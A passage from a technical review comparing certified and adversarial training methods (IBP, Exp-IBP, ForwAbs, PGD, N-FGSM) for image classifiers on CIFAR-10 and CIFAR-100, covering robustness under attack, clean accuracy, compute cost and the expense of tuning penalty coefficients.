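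Each IBP step takes little compute, but training usually needs many epochs because the radius has to grow slowly. De Palma and colleagues trained CNN-7 for 160 epochs with every method, increasing the radius over the first 80. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in per cent, with clean accuracy at 24/255 in the last column. The pass counts are estimates from the methods' definitions and leave out the regulariser that IBP and Exp-IBP use in the first half of training.

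| Training on CIFAR-10 | Pairs of passes | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | Clean, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 2 | 37.8 | 7.1 | 0.2 | 57.5 |
| ForwAbs | 2 to 3 | 37.9 | 17.6 | 14.4 | 30.2 |
| Exp-IBP | 4 | 38.4 | 20.7 | 14.8 | 23.0 |
| IBP | 2 to 3 | 29.4 | 21.7 | 16.7 | 23.5 |
| PGD-5 | 6 | 37.3 | 18.2 | 11.5 | 49.3 |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 40.1 | 21.1 | 15.1 | 40.0 |

IBP, which uses no attack, is the most robust method in the table at 24/255. Its confidence interval doesn't overlap PGD-10's at that radius, but the two overlap at 16/255. Nearly all of IBP's robustness is also provable, with a certified accuracy of 16.6% at 24/255. But its network misclassifies more than three quarters of unaltered images, while PGD-10's misclassifies 60%. At 8/255, IBP trails PGD-10 by almost 11 points under attack and 38 points in clean accuracy (39.4% against 77.1%). On CIFAR-100 at 24/255, its accuracy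 under attack is 3.8%, compared with 6.2% for PGD-10.

Combining the interval loss with a stronger attack, PGD-5 instead of N-FGSM, also helped at the largest radius. Exp-IBP then reached 16.5% at 24/255, about the same as plain IBP. This version needs about eight pairs of passes, which removes most of the reduction in compute relative to PGD-10.

Comparing the methods at an equal number of epochs overstates IBP's advantage. On the same network at 24/255, PGD-10 reached 16.0% with the 30-epoch schedule and 15.1% with 160 epochs, so the shorter schedule reduces IBP's lead from 1.6 points to 0.7. Multiplying epochs by pairs of passes gives 330 for the short PGD-10 run, 1,760 for the long one, and between 320 and 480 for IBP, so IBP's total is similar to or higher than the short run's. The schedules also use different optimisers, so the number of epochs may not be the only reason PGD-10 improved.

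Earlier studies reported that IBP could beat multi-step training under attack on MNIST at large radii, and even on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. De Palma and colleagues' results at 8/255 suggest the opposite.

### Tuning runs

A penalty adds at least one setting that adversarial training lacks. MMR, for example, needs a weight and two thresholds. Good values often don't carry over from one task to another. The best penalty weights Liu and colleagues found for PER ranged from 0.0003 to 1.

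ForwAbs is a more extreme case because interval widths differ so much between networks. De Palma and colleagues chose coefficients ranging from 10⁻²⁴ to 10⁻⁸. On CNN-5, they first chose 10, which left the network with little robustness to attacks, and found that 10⁻⁸ worked better only after widening their search. For PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, one run per setting predicted final performance poorly, so they trained each setting with five random seeds.

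Tuning can cancel out the compute saved per step. A run of Exp-IBP takes about four pairs of passes per batch, so two runs take more compute than one run of PGD-5. About four runs of ForwAbs take as much compute as one run of PGD-10. In most experiments, De Palma and colleagues limited trials by choosing a coefficient at one radius and reusing it at the others, but this made the networks less robust at some smaller radii.

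Adversarial training also needs tuning, at least of its learning rate and schedule, so a fair comparison would give each method the same total compute for trials and final training. The searches behind CTBench and the fronts of Kaulen and colleagues trained hundreds of networks per method. At that scale, the number of trials affects total compute more than whether each batch takes two or eleven pairs of passes.
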